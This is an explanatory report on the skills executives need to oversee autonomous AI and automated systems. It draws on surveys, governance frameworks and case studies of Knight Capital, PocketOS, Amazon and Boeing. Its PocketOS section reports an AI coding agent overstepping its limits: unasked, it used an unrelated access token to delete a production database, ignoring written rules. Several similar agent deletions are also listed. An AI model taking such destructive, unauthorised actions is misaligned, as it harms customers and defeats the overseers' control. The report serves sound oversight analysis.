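# Executive skills for overseeing autonomous AI systems: what leadership training needs to cover

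## What executives oversee and which skills they are said to need

Executives who oversee an AI system, whether senior managers or board directors, are accountable for it but do not operate it. They decide what the system may do, keep track of what it does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Executives have long done the same for human staff and ordinary software. The job changes when software places orders, moves money or alters records without anyone approving each step, because the actions have already happened by the time executives receive a report of them.

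### Autonomous AI systems and AI agents

An autonomous AI system, such as a bank's fraud model that blocks cards by itself, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. An AI agent is a more versatile kind of autonomous system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as databases, email or payments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers surround the model with tools and code, called scaffolding, so that it can plan, remember details and act towards a goal, which the user has often stated in ordinary language. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several agents working together over long periods with little supervision, though companies often use "AI agent" and "agentic AI" interchangeably.

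Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, uses purchasing as an example. Suppose a company lets an agent read a supplier's catalogue and recommend the cheapest printer paper. If the agent misreads a price, it spends no money, whether or not an employee notices the mistake. If the company then lets the agent place orders itself, the agent has more authority, even if the software hasn't changed. Nordqvist argues that permission to buy calls for spending limits, records and a way to interrupt mistakes. Management has to decide on all of these, because technical skill alone can't determine how much of the company's money a program should be free to spend.

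Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the chairs of the International AI Safety Report, said in a discussion covered by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that "having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight." Someone who uses a chatbot reads each answer before acting on it, while an agent can work for hours or days between checks.

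### In the loop, on the loop

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, sets out four degrees of autonomy adapted from OECD work. At the lowest, a purchasing agent only recommends purchases and a clerk makes them. With a human in the loop, the agent prepares an order but sends it only if the clerk approves. With a human on the loop, the agent sends the order unless the clerk steps in, so an order that nobody reviews still goes through. At the highest degree, the human is out of the loop and the agent buys on its own.

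Keeping a person in the loop for every action may be the safe choice for an agent that takes a handful of weighty actions a day, but it doesn't work for most agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes, holds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It also describes approval fatigue, in which users get so used to confirmation prompts that they approve without looking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of agents that ask permission only for consequential steps. Measurements by the AI company Anthropic, which the Singapore document cites, suggest that experienced users drift towards the on-the-loop arrangement, letting more actions through automatically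 but also interrupting the agent more often. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, therefore advises organisations to save human approval for checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether approvers still do their job properly.

Automation bias, which is closely related to approval fatigue, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), links the bias to people over-trusting systems that have performed reliably in the past. The bias is awkward to manage because reliable performance gives people good reason to relax. A clerk who has seen nine hundred correct orders will probably look less hard at the next one. An executive who has read four quarters of clean reports is in much the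 same position, but has less chance than the clerk of seeing the occasional order that does not fit.

### Three levels of oversight

In the purchasing example, a clerk, a head of procurement and a finance director could all claim to oversee the agent, but each would mean something different. The clerk is the operator, who watches the orders, approves those that need approval and halts the agent when something looks odd. The head of procurement owns the process, which includes choosing the suppliers the agent may use, adjusting its spending cap and deciding how many past orders someone rechecks each week. The finance director and the board decide whether software should spend the company's money at all, how large a loss the company could bear and what event would end the arrangement. They also answer for the result to shareholders, regulators and sometimes courts, though they may never see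 an order.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual article about software security, distinguishes an operator, a supervisor and an "accountable owner" in nearly the same way, and attributes much of the confusion about human oversight to treating them as one role. An operator needs to know the task and have enough information and time to judge each action. A supervisor needs a view of the whole process more than detailed knowledge of any one item. Ghanem gives the live watching to the supervisor, whereas a purchasing department might leave it with the clerk. The accountable owner sets the policy on which actions may run without approval, accepts the remaining risk, and answers even for actions that no person saw.

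Ghanem links the levels with an action envelope, a set of actions that people authorise in advance and that the machine may then take quickly. For the purchasing agent, this might cover orders under €500, from approved suppliers, that the company can cancel within a day. The ability to cancel matters most because it limits the harm from a mistake. Ghanem also wants the accountable owner to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models, so a finance director would not qualify if the finance department had built the agent.

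### How prepared organisations are

Large companies have mostly assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. In the survey behind IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 98% of executives said their organisation had done so formally, and 26% said it had a board committee for AI risk. They agreed much less on who is accountable when an AI agent does harm. Only 17% chose the chief information or technology officer, the most common answer.

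The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey for IBM in September 2026, with 3,221 executives at organisations of at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Its main results were these:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI-related incident reached the board or top management in the past year | 80% |
| Changed AI governance policy or framework in response (among those with such an incident) | 40% |
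| Run AI agents in production, the live setting where a system affects real customers, money or records | 35% |
| Press ahead within agreed risk limits when deployment outruns governance | 56% |
| Delay deployment until governance is ready | 33% |

The 80% figure covers very different events, because IBM counted agent failures, exposed data, faulty AI-driven decisions and security breaches as incidents. It also relies on executives' own unaudited reports. An incident that reached the board is partly good news, since somebody passed it upwards. As Nordqvist points out, a company that left its policy unchanged may still have retrained staff or altered the software. The 56% who press ahead say they do so within limits, which could be careful management or wishful thinking, depending on who set the limits and whether anyone checks them.

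Three-quarters of the executives IBM surveyed expected agents to have some autonomy over decisions by 2027, but only 37% said they had designed their governance to scale with agents. The same share had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of what gaps in AI governance could cost them. IBM sells AI governance products and consulting, so it benefits when executives feel unprepared. Its figures are best treated as self-reports from executives at large firms.

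In June, IBM (2026) published a separate global study of 2,000 senior technology executives, which supports the same conclusion and has the same commercial interest behind it. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Of all the executives, 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track, which is a problem for oversight because executives cannot set limits for agents that nobody has reported.

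### The skills

Executives in the September survey were asked what they would need by 2027 to manage agents that decide without approval at each step. They named legal terms for vendors' liability (33%), escalation thresholds (32%), real-time monitoring with audit trails (30%) and the ability to halt agents immediately across the company (29%). An escalation threshold is a condition, agreed in advance, at which a problem must go to a more senior person or body. All of these controls depend on the skill of the people using them. Someone has to set thresholds that bring serious problems to the board without overwhelming it with minor ones, and directors need to be able to tell a worrying pattern from a normal one to get much use from an audit trail.

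For *The Changing Nature of Leadership in an Artificial Intelligence World* (2025), a University of South Carolina survey, Wright, Nyberg and colleagues wrote to almost 400 heads of human resources at large companies and received 176 responses. Asked which leadership competencies AI would make more important, respondents most often named strategic thinking (25 responses), change management (22), and technology and AI literacy (20), followed by emotional intelligence (18) and critical thinking, including the checking of AI output (15). AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use or supervise AI with an understanding of its benefits and risks. Most of these competencies concern leading staff through the arrival of AI, and none of the survey's themes covers deciding what an agent may do or when to switch it off.

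In *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop*, Daly, chief information officer at the training company Skillsoft, addresses supervision more directly. He argues that leaders now need to know when to intervene and when to trust the system, and that technical competence alone is no longer enough. People still disagree about how much technical knowledge good judgement requires. The demands on executives in the surveys, the governance guidance and commentary like Daly's can be grouped into seven skills, applied here to the purchasing agent.

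| Skill | What the executive does |
|---|---|
| Know what the system can and cannot do | Can say which purchases the agent handles well and where it tends to fail |
| Set the limits of its authority | Fixes how much it may spend, with whom, and which orders still need a person's approval |
| Read evidence about its performance | Asks for error rates and a sample of real orders, and notices what the figures leave out |
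| Challenge those who propose it | Presses the sponsor and the vendor on what could go wrong and how they tested for it |
| Judge legal and ethical questions | Decides whether the company may, and should, let software drop a small supplier |
| Escalate or stop | Passes a problem up at the agreed threshold, or halts the agent before the full facts are in |
| Report failures candidly | Tells the board, regulators or customers what happened, including management's own part in it |

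The South Carolina survey gives a rough idea of where leaders stand on some of these. Wright and colleagues asked heads of HR to rate most of their middle and upper-level leaders from 1 to 7. Leaders scored 6.2 for integrity and ethical standards, 5.7 for accountability, 4.6 for communication and transparency, and 4.2 for digital and technological dexterity, just above the midpoint. Taken at face value, the ratings suggest that leaders have the ethics the job requires but not the understanding. However, the ratings cover leadership in general, and they come from senior colleagues of some of the people rated. Ethics and understanding are also hard to separate in practice, because an honest director who does not understand what an AI agent did cannot give a candid account of it and may not notice that an ethical question has come up.

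### Forms of training

Training for these skills takes several forms, which differ mainly in how much participants decide for themselves. In a lecture, an expert explains how agents work and where they fail, and participants make no decisions. In a case discussion, participants consider what leaders at another organisation should have done about a real failure, already knowing how it ended. In a tabletop exercise, a group works through an invented incident and decides what to do without knowing the outcome. A facilitator feeds in new information, called an inject, such as news that the purchasing agent has just paid a supplier that does not exist and a journalist is on the phone. In role-play, participants take parts, so that one argues for the launch as the vendor and another questions the vendor as a director.

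A simulator reproduces the system and its controls so that people can act and see the results, as pilots do in flight simulators. A trial run uses the real system with limits on what it can do. In one version, shadow running, the agent processes real cases but its decisions take no effect. More active exercises usually end with a debrief, a structured review in which participants compare what they did with what the situation required.

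A lecture can plausibly teach someone what an agent is unable to do, but it seems much less likely to teach them to halt a profitable system on incomplete evidence with its sponsor in the room. The test for any form of training is transfer of training, the extent to which what people learn changes how they behave on the job.

Wright and colleagues found little consensus among companies on how to develop the skills that heads of HR had named. Respondents mentioned leadership training programmes most often (25 mentions), followed by AI workshops and summits (18), pilot programmes (15) and governance committees or task forces (12). Ten had taken no significant steps. Respondents were asked for anything "interesting or unique", so some firms with routine courses may not have mentioned them. In the follow-up, the CHRO Association's *2026 CHRO Survey* (2026), 91% of heads of HR put AI and digitisation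 among their five most immediate concerns, which suggests that the subject has since become pressing. About one in six said the widest gap in AI readiness or adoption was among senior executives who lack hands-on familiarity.

The South Carolina respondents' examples include a three-day technology summit for a company's top 30 people, a full-day session at Microsoft for an executive team, and a pilot in which a small group of leaders managed AI teams. One company was trying simulated scenarios, with AI coaching the managers. None of the quoted examples has leaders rehearse what they would do if an AI system went wrong.

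## Stopping a system in time: Knight Capital, PocketOS and Amazon

Executives can stop an automated system in time only if they learn of the problem before most of the damage has happened. In three failures, the people in charge had very different amounts of time to act. In 2012 the stockbroker Knight Capital traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in about nine seconds. Amazon's retail website broke down several times in one week in March 2026, after months of other incidents. Knight's software followed fixed instructions and few people would call it AI, but it placed orders without a person approving each one, so Knight's managers faced the same supervision problem.

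### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The most detailed account of its failure is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight consented to the order as part of a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

The trouble started in a program called SMARS, which took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Knight was updating SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August 2012. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. To turn it on, Knight reused the yes-or-no setting that had once turned on Power Peg.

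Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, the old function would send orders without end if anything switched it on.

Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one server. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work. At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The emails would have puzzled most readers, since they named a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier. But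 they named the right program, and the first arrived almost an hour and a half before the first bad trade.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. That server received 212 customer orders and kept trading on each, however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Within about 45 minutes it had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The trading also affected other investors, because in 37 stocks Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

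Senior staff saw part of this when the market opened, as a large position built up in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. Knight's monitoring tool could not block orders, sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

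Knight had no procedure for such an incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first step in many software failures, but here it exposed the old code on those servers, and incoming orders began to trigger Power Peg there too. Unlike the repair, disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the trading without a correct diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

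Knight had a cheaper warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery and mistakenly kept using the test data after the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons. Knight already had automatic shutdowns that halted trading for some of one group's strategies when results passed a set limit. Even an executive who couldn't read code could have asked why the order router had nothing similar.

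### What the chief executive certified

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must describe these controls in writing and review them at least once a year. The chief executive must also certify annually that the controls and procedures comply with the rule, which is intended to make senior management responsible for checking that they work.

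In March 2012, five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" in place to comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive had believed the certificate was correct. It still found the certificate defective, because a firm can have processes for complying with a rule and still break it.

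The certificate's wording did Knight little harm on 1 August. With the right wording, the certificate would have been untrue, and SMARS would have traded the same way. The reviews behind the certificate had more serious gaps. Knight's initial assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Neither it nor the later reviews covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Staff also disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or just note that it existed.

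Before signing, the chief executive received a report with supporting certificates from eight senior employees. The report contained a similar drafting error, and all eight believed that Knight complied. Their certificates added little protection because none of the reviews had examined the main danger. The chief executive also knew that the written description of Knight's controls was still under revision. That description did not include the desk responsible for the $7.5 million loss until July 2012.

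Training can address this skill quite directly. A trainer could give executives a certificate and its supporting file, leaving an important system out of the file, and ask whether they would sign. Spotting a wrong word would matter less than asking which systems the reviewers had left out, which failures they had considered and whether anyone had tested the controls against those failures.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to review their controls and certificates. The fine was small compared with the trading loss, so a firm that worried only about the regulator would have misjudged its main risk.

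### PocketOS's nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setting for testing changes, when it ran into login details that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, and Railway's system deleted the volume that held the production database.

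PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token could also delete live data. Crane wrote that Railway gave no warning of this and no way to restrict a token to particular tasks. Railway disputes the second point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its developer relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, listed several levels of access, from a whole account down to a single project. He conceded that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token more access than it needed. On both accounts, PocketOS did not know it had given software the power to delete its customers' records.

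No person had to approve the deletion. If someone had deleted the volume through Railway's website, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing the data, and the customer could have cancelled the deletion. But when software sent the same command directly, Railway carried it out immediately. Railway had built this way of sending commands for automated scripts, which companies use so that nobody has to be present.

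PocketOS had written rules telling the agent not to take destructive steps without a request. Such rules are part of the model's input, and the model may not follow them. With a restricted token, Railway's system would have refused the command regardless of what the agent produced. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it generated a list of the rules it had broken, which he called a confession. A language model's later explanation is newly generated text and may not reflect what led to the action, so the command and the token's permissions are much better evidence.

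The backups that PocketOS relied on were in the same volume as the database, so they disappeared with it. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume would also delete its backups. The most recent other copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen.

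The data therefore still existed, but Crane did not know that. He publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the database. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

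On Sunday Crane reported that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and that the company had restored the data within 30 minutes. The chief executive confirmed the figure to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Much of the harm to the rental companies therefore came from the long wait before the recovery began. An executive could not have interrupted the deletion, but could have found out beforehand who at Railway could authorise an emergency recovery and how quickly Railway had promised to act.

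Each side's account serves its own interests. Crane had contacted lawyers when he wrote his, and Railway's article also promotes its own tools for AI agents. But the two accounts agree on the token, the immediate deletion and the lack of any confirmation step. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions sent by software would now also wait 48 hours.

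Similar cases occurred before and after PocketOS. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that a Replit agent had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) described an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) described an agent with access to a production server that had reportedly wiped a finished season. News stories about single companies cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that PocketOS was not an isolated case.

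### Amazon's outages and the added reviews

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. The longest, on 5 March, lasted about six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, viewing their accounts or seeing prices. Fortune (2026) cited more than 22,000 user reports on Downdetector, a website that tracks outages.

On 10 March Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, devoted a regular operations meeting to the problem. The briefing note became the centre of a public dispute. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single failure could affect a great deal else. The factors it listed included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards.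 *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the pattern went back to the third quarter of 2025. It also reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the note, and that somebody had removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

AI was only part of the internal diagnosis. In Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, Treadwell also blames corrupted data, staff bypassing authorisation requirements, and weak safeguards in systems that control other systems. The same report traces at least one disruption to Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant.

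Amazon replied publicly that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon maintained that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had allowed a user error to spread further than it should have. Quinn (2026) dates the statement to 11 March in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a commentary critical of Amazon, and says the company's communications had shifted from "informing" to "coping".

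The two versions conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who takes bad advice from an AI tool and then makes the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. Amazon's reply also covered a few outages within a week, while the briefing note described a trend over months. Still, the error began with an AI tool's advice, so it is hard to accept that the cause was unrelated to AI. Executives can learn more from Amazon's admission that one engineer's mistake could spread too far, because that weakness would have been dangerous whoever had given the advice.

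Reports of what Amazon did next also conflict. The Financial Times reported that AI-assisted changes would need approval from senior engineers. Treadwell wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site, according to CNBC documents that Roytburg cites. NDTV, drawing on Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The extra reviews may have applied to every change in those systems, whether or not AI was involved, which would make the denial literally true but would not explain the Financial Times' more specific report.

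In the incident that Amazon acknowledged, a person already stood between the AI tool and the website and followed the tool's advice. A senior reviewer would have helped only by checking that advice against a more reliable source than the outdated wiki. Senior reviewers can also suffer from approval fatigue. In June, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reported that Amazon's top security engineer thinks people are too inconsistent for repeated approvals to work well.

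Those limits are a reason to confine extra reviews to a few critical systems for a short period, while engineers build something more dependable. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the reset as a temporary measure while the company strengthened its longer-term safeguards.

In October, Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, explains that outcomes matter most, not the tools an engineer uses. This makes it harder for an engineer to blame an AI tool for a bad change. Senior management still has to decide how much of the business one engineer's change can disrupt.

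### Stopping during an incident and setting limits beforehand

More time does not guarantee better control. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in August that Amazon had spent $1.8 million on a failed AI coding project and that nobody had noticed the overspending for nearly five months. By contrast, Knight's senior staff saw their problem when the market opened. The following comparison includes the measures that could have helped in each case, some of them inferred from what went wrong.

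| Event | Time available | What people could have done then | What would have helped beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's unwanted trading | About 45 minutes | Disconnect SMARS from the market | Limits that block orders automatically, and staff with authority to disconnect |
| Deletion at PocketOS | About 9 seconds | Nothing | A restricted token, a delay before deletion and separate backups |
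| Recovery at PocketOS | More than 30 hours | Reach someone at Railway who could restore the data | An emergency contact and an agreed recovery time |
| Amazon's longest outage | About 6 hours | Isolate or reverse the faulty change | Review of critical changes, and limits on how far one can spread |
| Amazon's AI overspending | Nearly 5 months | Compare the bills with the budget | A spending cap with an automatic alert |

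A rehearsed decision to stop could have made a large difference at Knight. If the trades came at a steady pace, disconnecting SMARS after ten minutes would have prevented more than three-quarters of them. The money saved is harder to estimate, because the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. But even a quick human decision would have come far too late to enforce the $2 million limit, which Knight's unwanted positions would have passed in about one second at the same pace. Knight needed automatic limits to contain the first losses, and people ready to disconnect the system if those limits proved inadequate.

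Before staff can stop a system quickly, executives have to decide who may disconnect it without asking permission, at what loss or error rate, and which customers will go without service. A technician who suspects a fault but fears being blamed for cutting off customers will tend to keep looking for a repair. A legal power to override or stop an AI system is of little help to staff who don't know when to use it.

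A tabletop exercise modelled on Knight could train this. The facilitator might announce an unexplained position three minutes after the market opens. Five minutes later, the technology team asks for more time, then proposes removing the latest update. The group has to choose between waiting, approving the repair and disconnecting the system, without knowing the cause. In the debrief, participants can compare when they stopped the system with when their agreed threshold was reached. Some runs should be false alarms, because halting a working system also costs money, and executives who rehearse only disasters may learn to stop too readily.

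A failure like the one at PocketOS calls for different preparation, most of it before launch. Executives can ask the technical team to assume that an agent will take the most damaging action its access allows before anyone notices, and to explain what would be left afterwards. At PocketOS, the answer would have been a three-month-old backup. Executives do not need to inspect every access token, but they should be able to tell a limit that another system enforces from an instruction the agent may ignore. They should also ask when somebody last restored the backups successfully. A trial run on copies of the live data could reveal some of these weaknesses more safely.

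Limits set in advance can also give a person time to step in. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, so a customer can cancel one that would otherwise be over in seconds. Ghanem's action envelope uses the same principle by favouring actions that a company can cancel. A company could easily hold unusually large payments overnight, but a broker cannot hold customers' orders for two days, so it needs caps that take effect immediately. Choosing between a delay, a cap and a person's approval means weighing the harm from waiting against the harm from a mistake, which executives are usually better placed to judge than engineers.

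Amazon's experience suggests training executives to recognise patterns across incidents. The outages in March followed a run of incidents going back to the previous year. Executives could practise by reading a year of incident reports and deciding when separate faults justify slowing down changes across the company. They would need to read the reports one at a time, because any run of outages looks like a warning in hindsight.

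### Could executives have prevented engineering faults?

A software engineer might object that all of this is beside the point because the failures were technical. A technician missed a server, a token had too much access, and a wiki was out of date. The SEC's findings partly support this objection, since it concluded that a simple double-check of Knight's new code could have averted the disaster. A leadership course would not have taught Knight's chief executive to find a forgotten function on the eighth server.

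But somebody had to require the double-check. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the group responsible for SMARS did not. The firm had also set a position limit without connecting it to anything that could enforce it. It is management's job to decide that every critical system must meet the same standard, and to pay for the work. Although engineers may have caused the error, management's decisions had a large effect on how much money the firm could lose from it.

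The PocketOS case is harder to use as an argument for executive training. Crane ran a software company, had created the token himself and understood the technology well enough to explain the failure in detail, but he did not know what the token could do. Teaching executives more about AI would probably not have helped much, but routinely listing every credential an agent could reach might have. The main remedy was also partly outside his control, because only Railway could add a delay to its deletion command. PocketOS could control whether it kept a recent backup with another company.

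Investigators also look hardest at the controls that failed. Many firms probably had unread emails and loose access permissions in the same years without a disaster, and nobody wrote reports about them. Three failures cannot show how often better questions from executives would have prevented a failure, or whether executives who had practised asking those questions would remember to ask them under pressure. The case for training is strongest where executives already had the information and the authority to act. Knight's managers had both after October 2011, when they knew about a $7.5 million loss and had ten months to ask what else could send the wrong orders.

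## The Boeing 737 MAX and what reaches the board

Knight's managers could see an unexplained position building up, but shareholders who sued Boeing's directors said the board had no regular way to learn about safety problems in the company's aircraft. The suit followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Shareholders sued again after another accident in 2024, but by then the board was receiving a great deal of safety information.

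### MCAS and the two crashes

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To make it handle like the earlier models, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a piece of software. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle was too large while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down.

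MCAS was conventional automation, not AI. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. But it acted without a pilot's approval and relied on only one of the two vanes at a time. If that vane was faulty, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, then do it again seconds after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018 a false reading set it off soon after Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing then told airlines about MCAS and pointed pilots to an existing procedure for cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault struck Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew cut the power but could not regain control, and all 157 people on board died.

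The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report.

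### The training Boeing wanted airlines to avoid

Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It was competing with Airbus's A320neo and wanted to offer airlines an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course. Simulator training would have cost airlines money and taken pilots away from flights. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Presenting MCAS as an important new function would have made that requirement more likely.

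JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reported that the House investigators also criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots unfamiliar with MCAS. Boeing had evidence against those assumptions from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic.

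In January 2020, while the MAX was still out of service, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. That September, regulators and flight crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London to review Boeing's training proposals, according to Good Morning America (2020).

An executive could have questioned the original policy without understanding stabilisers. Boeing's sales depended on the claim that pilots needed no simulator time, which was a good reason to ask who had tested that claim and what had happened in the tests.

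### What the shareholders alleged

Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, so the suit went to that state's Court of Chancery, where judges decide company law disputes without a jury. Because the shareholders sued on Boeing's behalf, any money recovered would go to the company.

In 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the shareholders' claim against Boeing's directors proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The shareholders alleged that before the crashes no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and no channel brought employees' safety complaints to the directors. Management sometimes mentioned safety in its reports, but it decided when and what to report. The directors held their first call about the Lion Air crash more than three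 weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional.

The judge ruled before trial, at a stage when she had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true and decide whether they would support a claim. She concluded that they would, both because the board had allegedly set up no system for monitoring safety and because it had allegedly ignored the warning from the first crash. The parties settled before the facts could be tested at trial.

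Even a well-informed board might not have heard about a single vane before October 2018, because directors can discuss very few of the design choices in Boeing's aircraft. The case for better board information is stronger for the four months between the crashes. The directors then knew that a new aircraft had crashed, and they could have asked what Boeing's engineers expected to happen if the same fault occurred again.

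The settlement came in November 2021 and the court approved it the following March. As Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, recounts, it provided for a payment of $237.5 million to Boeing, which the directors' insurers covered. It also set out changes to the way Boeing governed safety, some of which the company had already begun in 2019:

- an independent board committee for aerospace safety
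- a safety organisation within the company that reports to both the chief engineer and that committee
- regular safety reports to the committee and the full board
- at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety
- separate people as chief executive and chair of the board

Most of these terms concern the flow of information. The most important is the safety organisation's link to the committee, because it gives directors a source other than the chief executive, whose pay and reputation may depend on keeping production on schedule.

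### The duty of oversight

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. The modern duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about illegal payments at a healthcare company, and the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed it in *Stone v. Ritter* ten years later. Directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any system for reporting problems, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it or the warnings it produces.

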